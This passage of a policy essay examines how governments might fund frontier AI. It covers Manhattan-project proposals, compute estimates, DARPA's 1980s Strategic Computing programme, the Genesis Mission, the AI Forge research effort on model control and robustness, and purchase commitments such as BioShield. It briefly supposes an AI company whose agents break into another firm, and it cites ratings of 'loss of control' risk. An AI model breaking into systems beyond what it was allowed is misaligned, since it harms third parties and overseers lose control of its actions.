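Five months after his essay, the idea received official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

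The recommendation shares little with the Manhattan Project besides the name. The Commission asked for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a high priority rating for their supplies. It did not specify a budget, a manager or a site. Congress could follow the recommendation fully by funding several companies that kept competing with one another.

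The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposes several parallel "moonshots" in its memo to the President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits would come faster. A general would run it under the President's AI adviser, an arrangement modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme. The think tank argues that several such projects are affordable because AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend purely on hardware.

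*America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) takes security as its starting point. Harris and Harris, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and staff at AI laboratories. They want a new data centre with security built in from the start, a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, and counterintelligence operations to disrupt rival projects. They leave open whether the state should nationalise the laboratories or hire them.

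The government might not need to nationalise anything. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can compel companies to accept contracts that serve national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a project with first claim on AI chips could make large training runs elsewhere almost impossible, which would amount to a ban. Lawyers dispute whether the Act grants that much power without approval from Congress or the courts.

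Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They want an open, civilian programme with seven strands: spreading AI through the economy, useful civilian applications, research that companies neglect, safety and security, a national store of data, new power stations, and diplomacy with China.

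Many of these ideas are sensible, but together they do not resemble Apollo, which had one goal that everyone could see NASA reach. A programme with seven aims and customers across the whole economy looks much more like the energy research of the 1970s. Its supporters would do better to defend each part separately than to rely on the prestige of the Moon landing.

### What 0.4% of GDP would buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project could train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and 500 times as many as the largest training run as of July 2025. Berg and Ho neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

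They reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with $244 billion a year for three years, or about 0.8% of GDP, which they describe as the Apollo-era peak. This is double Stine's figure because they count all of NASA's spending. They assume that four-fifths of the money goes to hardware, that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, and that the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second uses the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP and gives half as many operations, about 2,800 times the number used to train GPT-4.

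The second method forecasts the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and assumes that the project takes over most of the AI computing in the United States. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. If the chips were all in one place, they would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could arrange that much power, partly because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027.

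These assumptions are generous. They take political support for granted and leave out most of the difficulty of obtaining the chips, including the higher prices that so large an order would cause. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, could also cut off the chip supply. Developers usually work up to a huge training run through a series of smaller ones, and more money cannot easily speed this up. The timetable also assumed three years of spending from 2025, so a project that began in 2027 would finish later.

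Berg and Ho expected American AI hardware to cost about $230 billion a year without a national project, nearly the same as the $244 billion in their first calculation, so the project would gain its advantage mainly by putting everyone's chips to work on one model. They estimated that pooling alone would give the largest developer four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year.

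Private spending is now well above the historical benchmark. Berg and Ho valued 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion, and growth of around 5% in cash terms since then brings that to about $128 billion. For 2026 alone, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Even if only a quarter of that went on AI computing in the United States, it would be a larger share of the economy than the government spent on the bomb or on Apollo in their peak years.

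This removes one of the original arguments for a state project. In 2020 Levin and Maas had good reason to describe spending on this scale as effectively beyond the private sector's means. For larger general-purpose models, the chance that companies will build them anyway (q in the decision rule) is now very high. If investors lost confidence, q could fall and the state might be the only buyer left. It would then be well placed to buy data centres cheaply, which is a reason to wait.

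### The case for a single project

The remaining arguments concern things that private money does not buy.

Security is the most persuasive of them. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the published version is redacted, but some public evidence is consistent with it. For example, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. If a rival can copy the model weights, whoever funded the training has also funded the rival's model.

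Companies also have a weak incentive to prevent this. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he thought executives there understood the danger but neglected it because better security would slow them down in the race to AGI. He called this a guess, but a laboratory does bear the full cost of guarding its weights, while much of the harm from a theft falls on the country. Harris and Harris add that a secure data centre takes years to build. Waiting for proof that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is close could therefore mean starting too late. This is the clearest form of the argument for pre-funding, and q is low because no customer is asking for protection against a foreign intelligence service at that price.

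A single project could also slow down to investigate warning signs. When several companies compete, a developer that delays a training run to do this may be overtaken by a less careful one. Aschenbrenner argued that a unified effort could give up part of its lead over foreign rivals to work on safety. This works only if the project has a lead and the people in charge are willing to give it up.

He also argued that if AI becomes the most powerful weapon, no chief executive should have sole authority over it. Elected governments already control armies strong enough to overthrow them. Courts, laws and military custom have long kept those armies in check, and no company has safeguards with a comparable record.

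### The case against it

A single project would concentrate power in the executive branch, and its secrecy would weaken the checks Aschenbrenner relies on. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a blank cheque. Fewer than a dozen people considered how the government should use the bomb, according to Wellerstein, and when Chicago scientists questioned its purpose towards the end of the war, nobody in power took their proposals seriously.

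As a remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk, and staff would have a protected way to object. This would be a great improvement on 1944, but it would fail if the President could dismiss board members at will or classify a dispute so that nobody outside heard of it. Congress would have to settle both points in the law that created the project, when it would be under the most pressure to hurry.

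Soviet spies deeply penetrated even the Manhattan Project, despite its secrecy, so Stalin knew about it while most of Congress did not. A single site would be easier to guard than half a dozen laboratories, but a spy who got inside would find everything in one place. Harris and Harris themselves say that a large fraction of the researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals. If stricter vetting excluded them, a single government project would lose people it needed, and some might go to work for its rivals. The Manhattan Project was suspicious of outsiders, but it depended heavily on scientists who had fled Europe.

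Centralisation would also end the competition that has produced the current models. Supporters can reply that Groves ran rival methods inside one project, and the Special Competitive Studies Project wants its moonshots to run in parallel for the same reason. But parallel projects would have to share the chips, and Berg and Ho's enormous training run requires giving nearly all of them to one model. The government would therefore struggle to run rival projects and also train the largest possible model. It would also have to take computing away from the hospitals, banks and software firms that use it now, and the $244 billion does not account for that loss.

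A project that exists to win a race will find it hard to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists' fear of a German bomb had proved mistaken. Apollo shows that a crash programme can pause and still succeed. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA kept its crews on the ground for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon on time. But NASA could contain that disaster, and the worst failures that people fear from AI might leave no one able to redesign the system. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants checkpoints at which the project must show that it is safe to continue, and emergency stops that either technical staff or leaders can trigger.

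*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with three other futures. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for the ability to halt AI development worldwide. They rate a national project as low-risk for misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and a lasting bad regime. They rate continued private development with light regulation as high-risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium-risk for the other two. These ratings are judgements, and people who think AI will be easier to control would score both options differently. Still, the comparison suggests that a supporter of a national project must believe that better protection against theft and misuse outweighs a greater danger of war and of abuse by the government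 itself.

The government could get some of the benefits of a single project without creating one. It could build a few highly secure data centres and let competing companies train models there, or it could pay for the guards, vetted staff and tamper-resistant hardware that companies will not buy for themselves. Either would address much of the security problem, cost less than taking over the industry, and preserve some competition. The case for full centralisation would become much stronger if companies kept losing their model weights even with this help, or if testing showed that a model was too dangerous for any private owner to hold.

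## Research programmes run by public agencies

Governments can also fund advanced technology through a research agency instead of a single large project. The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Pentagon set up after Sputnik. In the 1980s DARPA spent about $1 billion trying to build intelligent machines, partly out of fear that Japan would do so first. That programme is the closest precedent for the current US effort.

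### How a DARPA programme works

A programme manager leads each programme. Managers are typically scientists or engineers who join from a university, a company or a military laboratory and leave after three to five years. Because the term is fixed, they have a reason to start quickly and no long career at the agency to protect. However, a programme can easily run past its manager's term, and the agency then loses the person who understood it.

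A DARPA programme manager first states a technical goal precisely enough for others to tell whether a team has reached it. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the mid-1970s, wrote a list of questions that managers still have to answer. They include what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, what it would cost, and which tests would show progress.

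DARPA invites research proposals from universities and companies. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's 1980s programme of that name, describes a call for new computer designs in April 1987 that drew 38 responses. By September 1988, DARPA had awarded 15 contracts worth $55.7 million to seven universities and three companies.

Several teams usually work on the same problem in different ways, and the manager releases more money as they reach milestones. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on computer design, readily gave small sums to promising ideas but gave larger sums only after a design had worked and looked likely to scale up. Managers can also cancel projects. When budgets were cut in the mid-1980s, Squires carried out what he later called a "ruthless triage", sorting his projects by type of contractor and ending the weakest.

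DARPA does not buy equipment in quantity, so a military service or a company has to take over any prototype that works. Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, many projects received money only if a service set aside part of its own budget to continue them, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. This condition is a sensible protection against useless inventions, but it suits pre-funding badly because the people who would have to meet a threat may not see why they need anything before it arrives.

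Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. That can be a good record if the successes are valuable enough, but such a high failure rate also makes it hard to tell whether a programme is ambitious or badly run.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a project to develop what it called fifth-generation computers, which were meant to draw conclusions from facts and rules using many processors at once. The ministry wanted Japan to pioneer a technology and contribute to international research, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. A new institute led the work and built a series of prototypes. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the workforce at around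 100 young engineers.

Many Americans saw Japan as a rival preparing to take over an industry that modern weapons depended on. Roland and Shiman write that many members of Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union. American computer scientists were worried too, but they also saw that the project gave them a good argument for more funding.

The threat then faded. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" (story reproduced by San José State University). Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that people had called the project reckless at the start and now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

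Japan's Fifth Generation project still had defenders. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that Japan was paying for basic research to benefit the international community and never aimed at commercial competitiveness. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, most values the original plan, for which Japanese experts collected the best information worldwide, agreed on a view of the future and passed that view on to industry.

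If Nakamura and Shibuya are right, the American reaction looks worse, because Congress treated a basic research project as an attack on the computer industry. The United States spent more than twice as much on its response as Japan spent on the project.

### What Strategic Computing tried to do

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted to expand computer research. He pictured the field as a pyramid, with chip manufacturing and other shared facilities at the bottom, then microelectronics, computer design and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Advances at each level would make the next one possible. He did not want to promise particular products because he thought research was too unpredictable.

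DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not believe that Congress would pay for Kahn's pyramid. He wanted military applications with target dates, to show politicians what they were buying and give researchers definite goals. The October 1983 plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, although the two men disagreed about which should drive the other. Both men left in 1985, and later managers never settled the question. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme.

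Cooper's applications were a vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a planning system for the Navy. All three relied at least partly on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and all needed computers far more powerful than those of 1983. DARPA started work on the applications before such computers existed, assuming that other parts of the programme would supply them in time.

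### The three military demonstrations

The Pilot's Associate was supposed to help a pilot plan a mission, watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats and choose tactics. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. The companies paid half the costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter. In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised a mission and advised on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing.

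Faster machines could solve that problem, but it was harder to fix the conflicting advice that separate expert systems, each with its own objective, sometimes gave the pilot. Lockheed's engineers developed a way for the software to infer what the pilot was trying to do, which helped, but the system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit.

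The Navy's system did much better. DARPA's contractors installed it at Pearl Harbor, where it received the same data as the Pacific Fleet's headquarters but could not affect real operations. Naval officers used each version and told the developers what to fix. By 1987 it was doing some tasks in 90 minutes that usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy routinely used it to monitor the readiness of its ships.

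A related system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University did not have security clearances, and many did not want them. They built the system with invented data and sent a new version to a Navy laboratory twice a year. The Navy removed all classified information before returning it, so the researchers could not see how the Navy was using their work. The arrangement was clumsy, but it let the Navy employ people who would not have worked in a classified setting.

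The Autonomous Land Vehicle was meant to scout a battlefield without a driver. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a $10.6 million contract for the project. In May 1985 its vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of road in about 1,000 seconds, and that November it followed a course at up to 10 kilometres an hour. In the summer of 1987 it drove across country around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route it had planned itself.

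By then the demonstrations had begun to displace the research. Preparing for one could take six months and include 400 tests. For one demonstration, the team used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the test road but failed in a car park. Takeo Kanade, a computer vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put on a good show.

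The Army had never asked for such a vehicle. One officer, apparently unaware that it was an experiment, objected that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

A cheaper project, NavLab, outlived it. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had suspected that a company racing to meet contract deadlines would not try risky ideas, so he paid Carnegie Mellon to develop NavLab as a test vehicle. The first two vehicles cost $1.2 million. NavLab moved very slowly at first, but the team had no yearly demonstration to prepare for, so it could use accurate but slow methods and wait for faster computers.

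In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student on the project, described a neural network that learned to steer from images of roads. The technique is related to those behind today's AI models. In 1995 a later NavLab drove from Washington to San Diego, steering itself for 98% of the distance.

### Why the AI funding fell

The first cuts came from a deficit-reduction law that Congress passed in the mid-1980s, and had little to do with AI. The law imposed automatic cuts, and because President Reagan protected his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, more of the reduction fell on other defence research. Squires had hoped for $40 million for computer design in 1986 and got $24 million. He recovered some of the loss by helping the missile defence office with its computing, and that office contributed $209.2 million by 1992.

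In late 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He compared researchers who struggled towards a fixed goal to swimmers fighting a current, and thought that an agency with a modest budget should act more like a surfer and wait for a good wave. He believed that AI was possible in principle, but he compared pursuing it with existing methods to trying to row to the moon. He thought it needed new ideas, which a crash programme could not produce.

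Schwartz toured the laboratories and asked researchers to justify their funding. Senior scientists at Carnegie Mellon gave him a half-hour presentation on three years of measured progress, and he told them he saw none. DARPA's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

But he also raised the budgets for speech recognition and NavLab, and began funding research on neural networks while he reduced spending on expert systems. Those choices look good now, because sticking to the 1983 plan would have put more money into expert systems, the main disappointment, and less into methods that later succeeded.

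Schwartz thought the most promising technology was parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Squires shared his enthusiasm and began to pursue speed for its own sake. But most AI software of the time worked through problems one step at a time, so it could not use the new machines well. Parallel hardware eventually became essential for a kind of AI that the 1983 plan had not foreseen, because training a neural network involves enormous numbers of simple calculations that can run side by side.

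By 1990 DARPA was presenting its Strategic Computing work as high-performance computing, with scientific simulation among its goals. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised the agency for emphasising hardware while the software was still too primitive, and for favouring two suppliers. The programme formally ended on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman did not find an accounting of its cost, but Roland later obtained the figures through a freedom-of-information request.

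### Whether it failed

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed to produce machine intelligence because its parts never connected, but they think DARPA probably spent the money at least as effectively as other government research programmes did. DARPA commissioned their history, then withdrew its support, and never gave them full access to its records.

John Alic, reviewing a history of the programme in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("Computer technology", 2003), argues that it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because it had too many different aims for a simple verdict and new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He also points out that the book does not compare the programme's funding with what DARPA and other agencies were already spending on similar work, so readers cannot judge what the additional money bought.

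Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, takes a more negative view. The review essay *ARPA and SCI* attributes the mixed results mainly to timing, because many of the goals were not yet achievable. Timing fits the evidence better than bad management does. The managers often clashed, but even perfect coordination could not have provided the computing power and training data that neural networks needed.

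Much of the programme's work survived. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a speech system that recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, although it took ten times as long as the speaker. DARPA continued to support a service that made experimental chips for university researchers. It estimated that by late 1988 the programme had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. Enthusiasts claim that one product, a logistics program called DART, saved enough during the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the AI spending. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without vouching for it.

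Whether these results were worth $1 billion depends on what else the money could have funded. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead of AI. The question is fair, since Roland and Shiman also regard networking as the programme's great omission. But the Web ran on the internet, which grew out of an earlier DARPA programme, so the example also shows that a research agency's most valuable results may come long after it funds the work.

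DARPA's programme may have succeeded as a response to Japan, since the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. It may also have been unnecessary, because the Japanese project would probably have disappointed its sponsors whatever DARPA did.

### What economists have measured

A single history cannot show what would have happened without the public money. Economists have tried to find this out for defence research in general by looking for cases where funding changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

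Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, 2025) tested whether government funding replaces private research or attracts more of it. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics, to predict how much public money each industry would get. Their data covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual French firms. In the industry data, a 10% increase in publicly funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5% to 6%. Research employment also rose, so the money did more than push up salaries.

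Applying that figure to AI would be a mistake. Ten per cent of federal AI awards in 2024 was about $0.6 billion, while 5% of American private investment in AI that year was about $5.5 billion. Each additional federal dollar would therefore have to attract about nine private dollars, which is hardly credible when investors are already competing to fund the leading developers. Private investment is also a broader category than research. The study gives good reason to doubt that public research money always displaces private money, but it does not estimate the effect in a boom in which chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and part of any new funding could simply raise chip prices and salaries.

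Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War. The office signed more than 2,000 research contracts with universities and companies, in fields such as radar and electronics. Gross and Sampat used patents to compare places and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that received little, before and after the war. After the war, the heavily funded places produced more patents in the technologies that had been funded, and the difference lasted until at least 1970. High-technology employment and the number of new firms also rose in these places.

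This is strong evidence that a short burst of public research can have effects for decades, but weaker evidence that the whole country gained as much as the favoured places did, because some inventors and firms might otherwise have worked elsewhere. Bush was funding research when federal support for science was small and several of the industries barely existed. Frontier AI already has laboratories, suppliers and investors, most of them in a few places, so a similar burst would have much less to create. It could still have a large effect on a neglected speciality.

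*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) examined how an agency should ask for ideas. The Air Force had traditionally told small businesses which technology it wanted. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might use. The study compared firms that scored just high enough to win an award with firms that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

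Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital within two years by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of about 8%. It also made later military contracts more likely. A traditional award had no measurable effect on either. It did help firms win more traditional awards, and some companies had apparently come to specialize in applying for them.

This study is the most useful of the three for AI funding today. When companies know more than officials do about what is possible, an agency that writes a detailed specification will probably ask for something out of date. But the study covers small awards to small firms, and venture capital measures commercial promise. Investors have little reason to back a defence that has no paying customer. For that kind of work, the agency has to name the problem itself, but it can still leave the method open.

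### The Genesis Mission

The largest current programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, is building a shared platform of computing, data and AI tools. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for the mission (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). More than 15 agencies are taking part.

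Skinner (2026) lists what the agencies announced that week. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Pentagon.

| Agency and purpose | Sum | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, 278 research awards | up to $5 billion | Winners selected |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), 20 laboratories that AI can operate remotely | $400 million over four years | Awarded |
| NSF, six data centres for research and some planning grants | $83 million | Awarded |
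| NSF, datasets for AI | $100 million | Open to proposals until 4 November |
| War, fiscal 2026 | over $200 million | "On track" to be committed |
| War, fiscal 2027 | over $1.3 billion | Planned |

These sums total about $7 billion, but not all of it is new money. The Energy Department's figure is an upper limit, and the Pentagon's plan for 2027 depends on appropriations that Congress had not passed by the end of November. The White House did not state how much of its total was additional. Agencies are also contributing datasets and laboratories that taxpayers have already paid for, such as the genetic records of military veterans. These may still be very useful.

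Critics accuse the administration of cutting other research and then offering some of the money back to scientists willing to work on its priorities. Comparing each agency's total research budget before and after the programme would test this claim. If the Energy Department's total stays the same, Genesis has changed the subject of the research without increasing the amount. That could be worthwhile, but the research the department stopped funding would count against it.

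Genesis is also mostly a programme for using AI. The White House listed 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials and the analysis of old space data. None is to build a better general-purpose model. Universities lead 168 of the Energy Department's awards, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. Even if the awards reached the full $5 billion, they would average $18 million, far too little to train a frontier model but enough to run one on a scientific problem.

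A few parts of these programmes prepare for threats that have not yet arrived. The White House wants AI systems that detect unusual biological signatures, help identify where a pathogen came from, and trace nuclear material to its source. The Pentagon is also developing a computing system for biosecurity with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and plans to increase the system's funding from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027. Hospitals and drug companies have little reason to pay to find out who carried out an attack, so this money is more likely than another general AI subsidy to fund work that would not otherwise happen. Genesis also includes work on designing conventional and nuclear weapon components, for which the government is the only lawful customer.

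### AI Forge

A much smaller programme comes closer to the problems of frontier AI itself. NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge in 2026, in cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with developers on testing. They consulted frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and drew up 15 research challenges in three areas:

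- Interpretability, which means making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to the people who use it.
- Control, which means producing evidence that a model stays within set limits, and preparing ways to keep control of more capable ones.
- Adversarial robustness, which means building models that still work when an intelligent opponent attacks them.

University teams will lead the projects. A nonprofit will manage a forum in which the government, universities and companies choose and guide the work. The companies will contribute models, expertise and computing power that few universities could afford.

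NSF is only partly right that these problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. AI companies do study interpretability and control, since customers dislike unpredictable products, and a company whose agents break into another firm has an obvious reason to improve its containment. But a business may stop at the reliability its ordinary customers will pay for, while an army or an intelligence service needs a model that withstands a determined enemy. Companies also have little incentive to publish methods that would help their competitors. In the decision rule, q is well above zero for this research, but probably much lower than for larger models.

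The budget is small given the importance that officials attach to the problem. A Department of War statement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives $40 million for AI Forge but does not specify the period or how the agencies will divide the cost. That is less than a thousandth of the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure. It would pay 80 researchers $100,000 a year for five years, with nothing left for computing. A programme of this size can train people and test ideas, but it cannot keep pace with the companies' work on capability.

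Its design avoids some of the mistakes of the 1980s. The agencies will revise the challenges every six months, so they need not spend years on an outdated plan, and future users have taken part from the start. The intelligence agencies may still be unable to show the most important attacks to university researchers, who would then have to work with invented data, as Carnegie Mellon's researchers did. Because the goals will change twice a year, DARPA will also have to set tests that stay fixed long enough to measure progress.

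## Promises to buy

Under a purchase commitment, the state pays only for success, whereas AI Forge will pay its university teams whether or not they solve the problems it sets. Governments have made such commitments for vaccines and have placed microchip orders that worked in much the same way. In 2025 the Pentagon signed similar-looking agreements with four AI companies, but it initially committed only about $8 million of the $800 million reported in headlines.

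### How a promise moves risk

Suppose a product would cost a firm K to develop and has a chance s of working. The firm spends K either way but earns money only if the product works. To break even on average, it needs a payment of K/s on success, on top of the cost of making and delivering the product. If K is $500 million and s is 0.25, that payment is $2 billion. It has to be four times the development cost because, on average, three out of four such firms would lose everything they had spent.

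A firm that expects to earn M from private sales if it succeeds needs less from the state, which has to promise only

K/s − M

If M is $1.5 billion, the promise falls to $500 million. The state would have a one-in-four chance of paying it, so the expected cost is $125 million, while a grant covering all the development would cost $500 million for certain. If M is above $2 billion, the firm has good reason to go ahead without the state, so a promise would probably commit the state to paying for work the firm would do anyway.

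Officials rarely know s or M. The firm knows more and has a reason to understate both. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the firm needs only $1 billion, which private sales already cover, so the promise of $500 million achieves nothing.

The formula leaves out delay and the firm's cost of capital, which is the return its investors and lenders require. If they require 10% a year and the firm waits five years for its income, the original $500 million has to grow to about $805 million. The payment needed on success rises to $3.22 billion. With private sales still at $1.5 billion, the state's promise more than triples, to $1.72 billion.

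The formula also assumes that the buyer will pay as promised. A new government may lose interest, or an official may decide that the product narrowly misses the terms. In the version without delay, a firm that sees only an 80% chance of being paid would want a promise of $625 million instead of $500 million. American agencies have particular trouble making credible promises because they generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

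Even a credible promise shifts only the financial risk from the state to the firm. If the firm fails, the state keeps its money but has nothing to use when the threat arrives.

### Chips for missiles and the Moon

An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Engineers at two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the first versions in 1958 and 1959. The early chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, so few civilian customers wanted them. Designers of missiles and spacecraft were willing to pay more because they needed small, light and reliable computers.

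In 1962 the designers of Apollo's guidance computer chose Fairchild's chips, and the Air Force's contractor for the Minuteman II missile chose chips from Texas Instruments. Each early Apollo computer used about 4,100 chips, all of the same simple design. By the end of 1964 Texas Instruments had supplied 100,000 integrated circuits for Minuteman, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), and the missile accounted for a fifth of all integrated circuits sold in 1965.

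The economist John Tilton collected figures for the whole American industry in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | Average price of a chip | Value of US production | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

Dividing value by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968.

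The chips already existed in small numbers and the government bought them as each programme went along, so these orders were not strictly purchase commitments. But manufacturers could see that two programmes with high national priority would need large quantities for years, which made it worthwhile to build production lines. With practice, the companies produced fewer defective chips. The public orders made a large difference because private sales were close to zero at the start.

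The orders probably brought the commercial market for chips forward by some years, but nobody can say how many. Engineers were improving the manufacturing process anyway, and computer makers would eventually have wanted cheaper chips.

### Project BioShield

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress feared a much larger attack, and in 2004 it passed the Project BioShield Act, which set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments against biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Hardly any private customers want such products, so M was close to zero and the government had to cover nearly all of K/s.

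Appropriating the money in advance made the promise more credible than a plan to ask Congress for it later. Even so, Congress moved roughly $2 billion of it to other uses before the ten years ended.

The first large contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian company whose AIDS vaccine had recently failed in trials. In November 2004 the health department promised it $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen was to deliver the first 25 million within two years. The law allowed only a small advance, so the company had to finance most of the remaining work itself.

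The vaccine proved unstable in storage, and in November 2006 regulators stopped VaxGen from starting its next clinical trial. When the company missed the deadline for that trial in December, the department cancelled the contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2007 that the department had signed before the vaccine was developed enough and that VaxGen had accepted unrealistic terms. VaxGen told the GAO it had few other ways to raise money.

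The contract succeeded in shifting risk away from the government, which never had to pay the $877.5 million, but it failed to prepare the country for an attack. The country had lost two years, and officials went back to buying an older vaccine from its only manufacturer. A large payment on success does little for a company that runs out of money before it succeeds, and the established drug companies that could have afforded to wait mostly stayed away.

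In December 2006, Congress changed the terms to let the department pay up to half of a contract's value as the company reached milestones. It also created an agency to fund development before a product was ready for a BioShield order.

Later contracts worked better. In 2007 the government ordered 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic for about $500 million. No smallpox attack came, but the vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease that spread through the United States in 2022. By then most of the original doses had expired, and clinics ran short. The earlier spending had produced a working vaccine and a factory that could make it, but the government had not kept up funding for the stockpile.

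### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, too late to count as pre-funding. It is still a useful precedent because the government combined promises to buy with advance payments and backed several suppliers at once. By the end of 2020, the government had committed roughly $18 billion.

Pfizer's contract came closest to a pure promise to buy. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses. Pfizer could afford to take the risk, and its partner BioNTech had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government.

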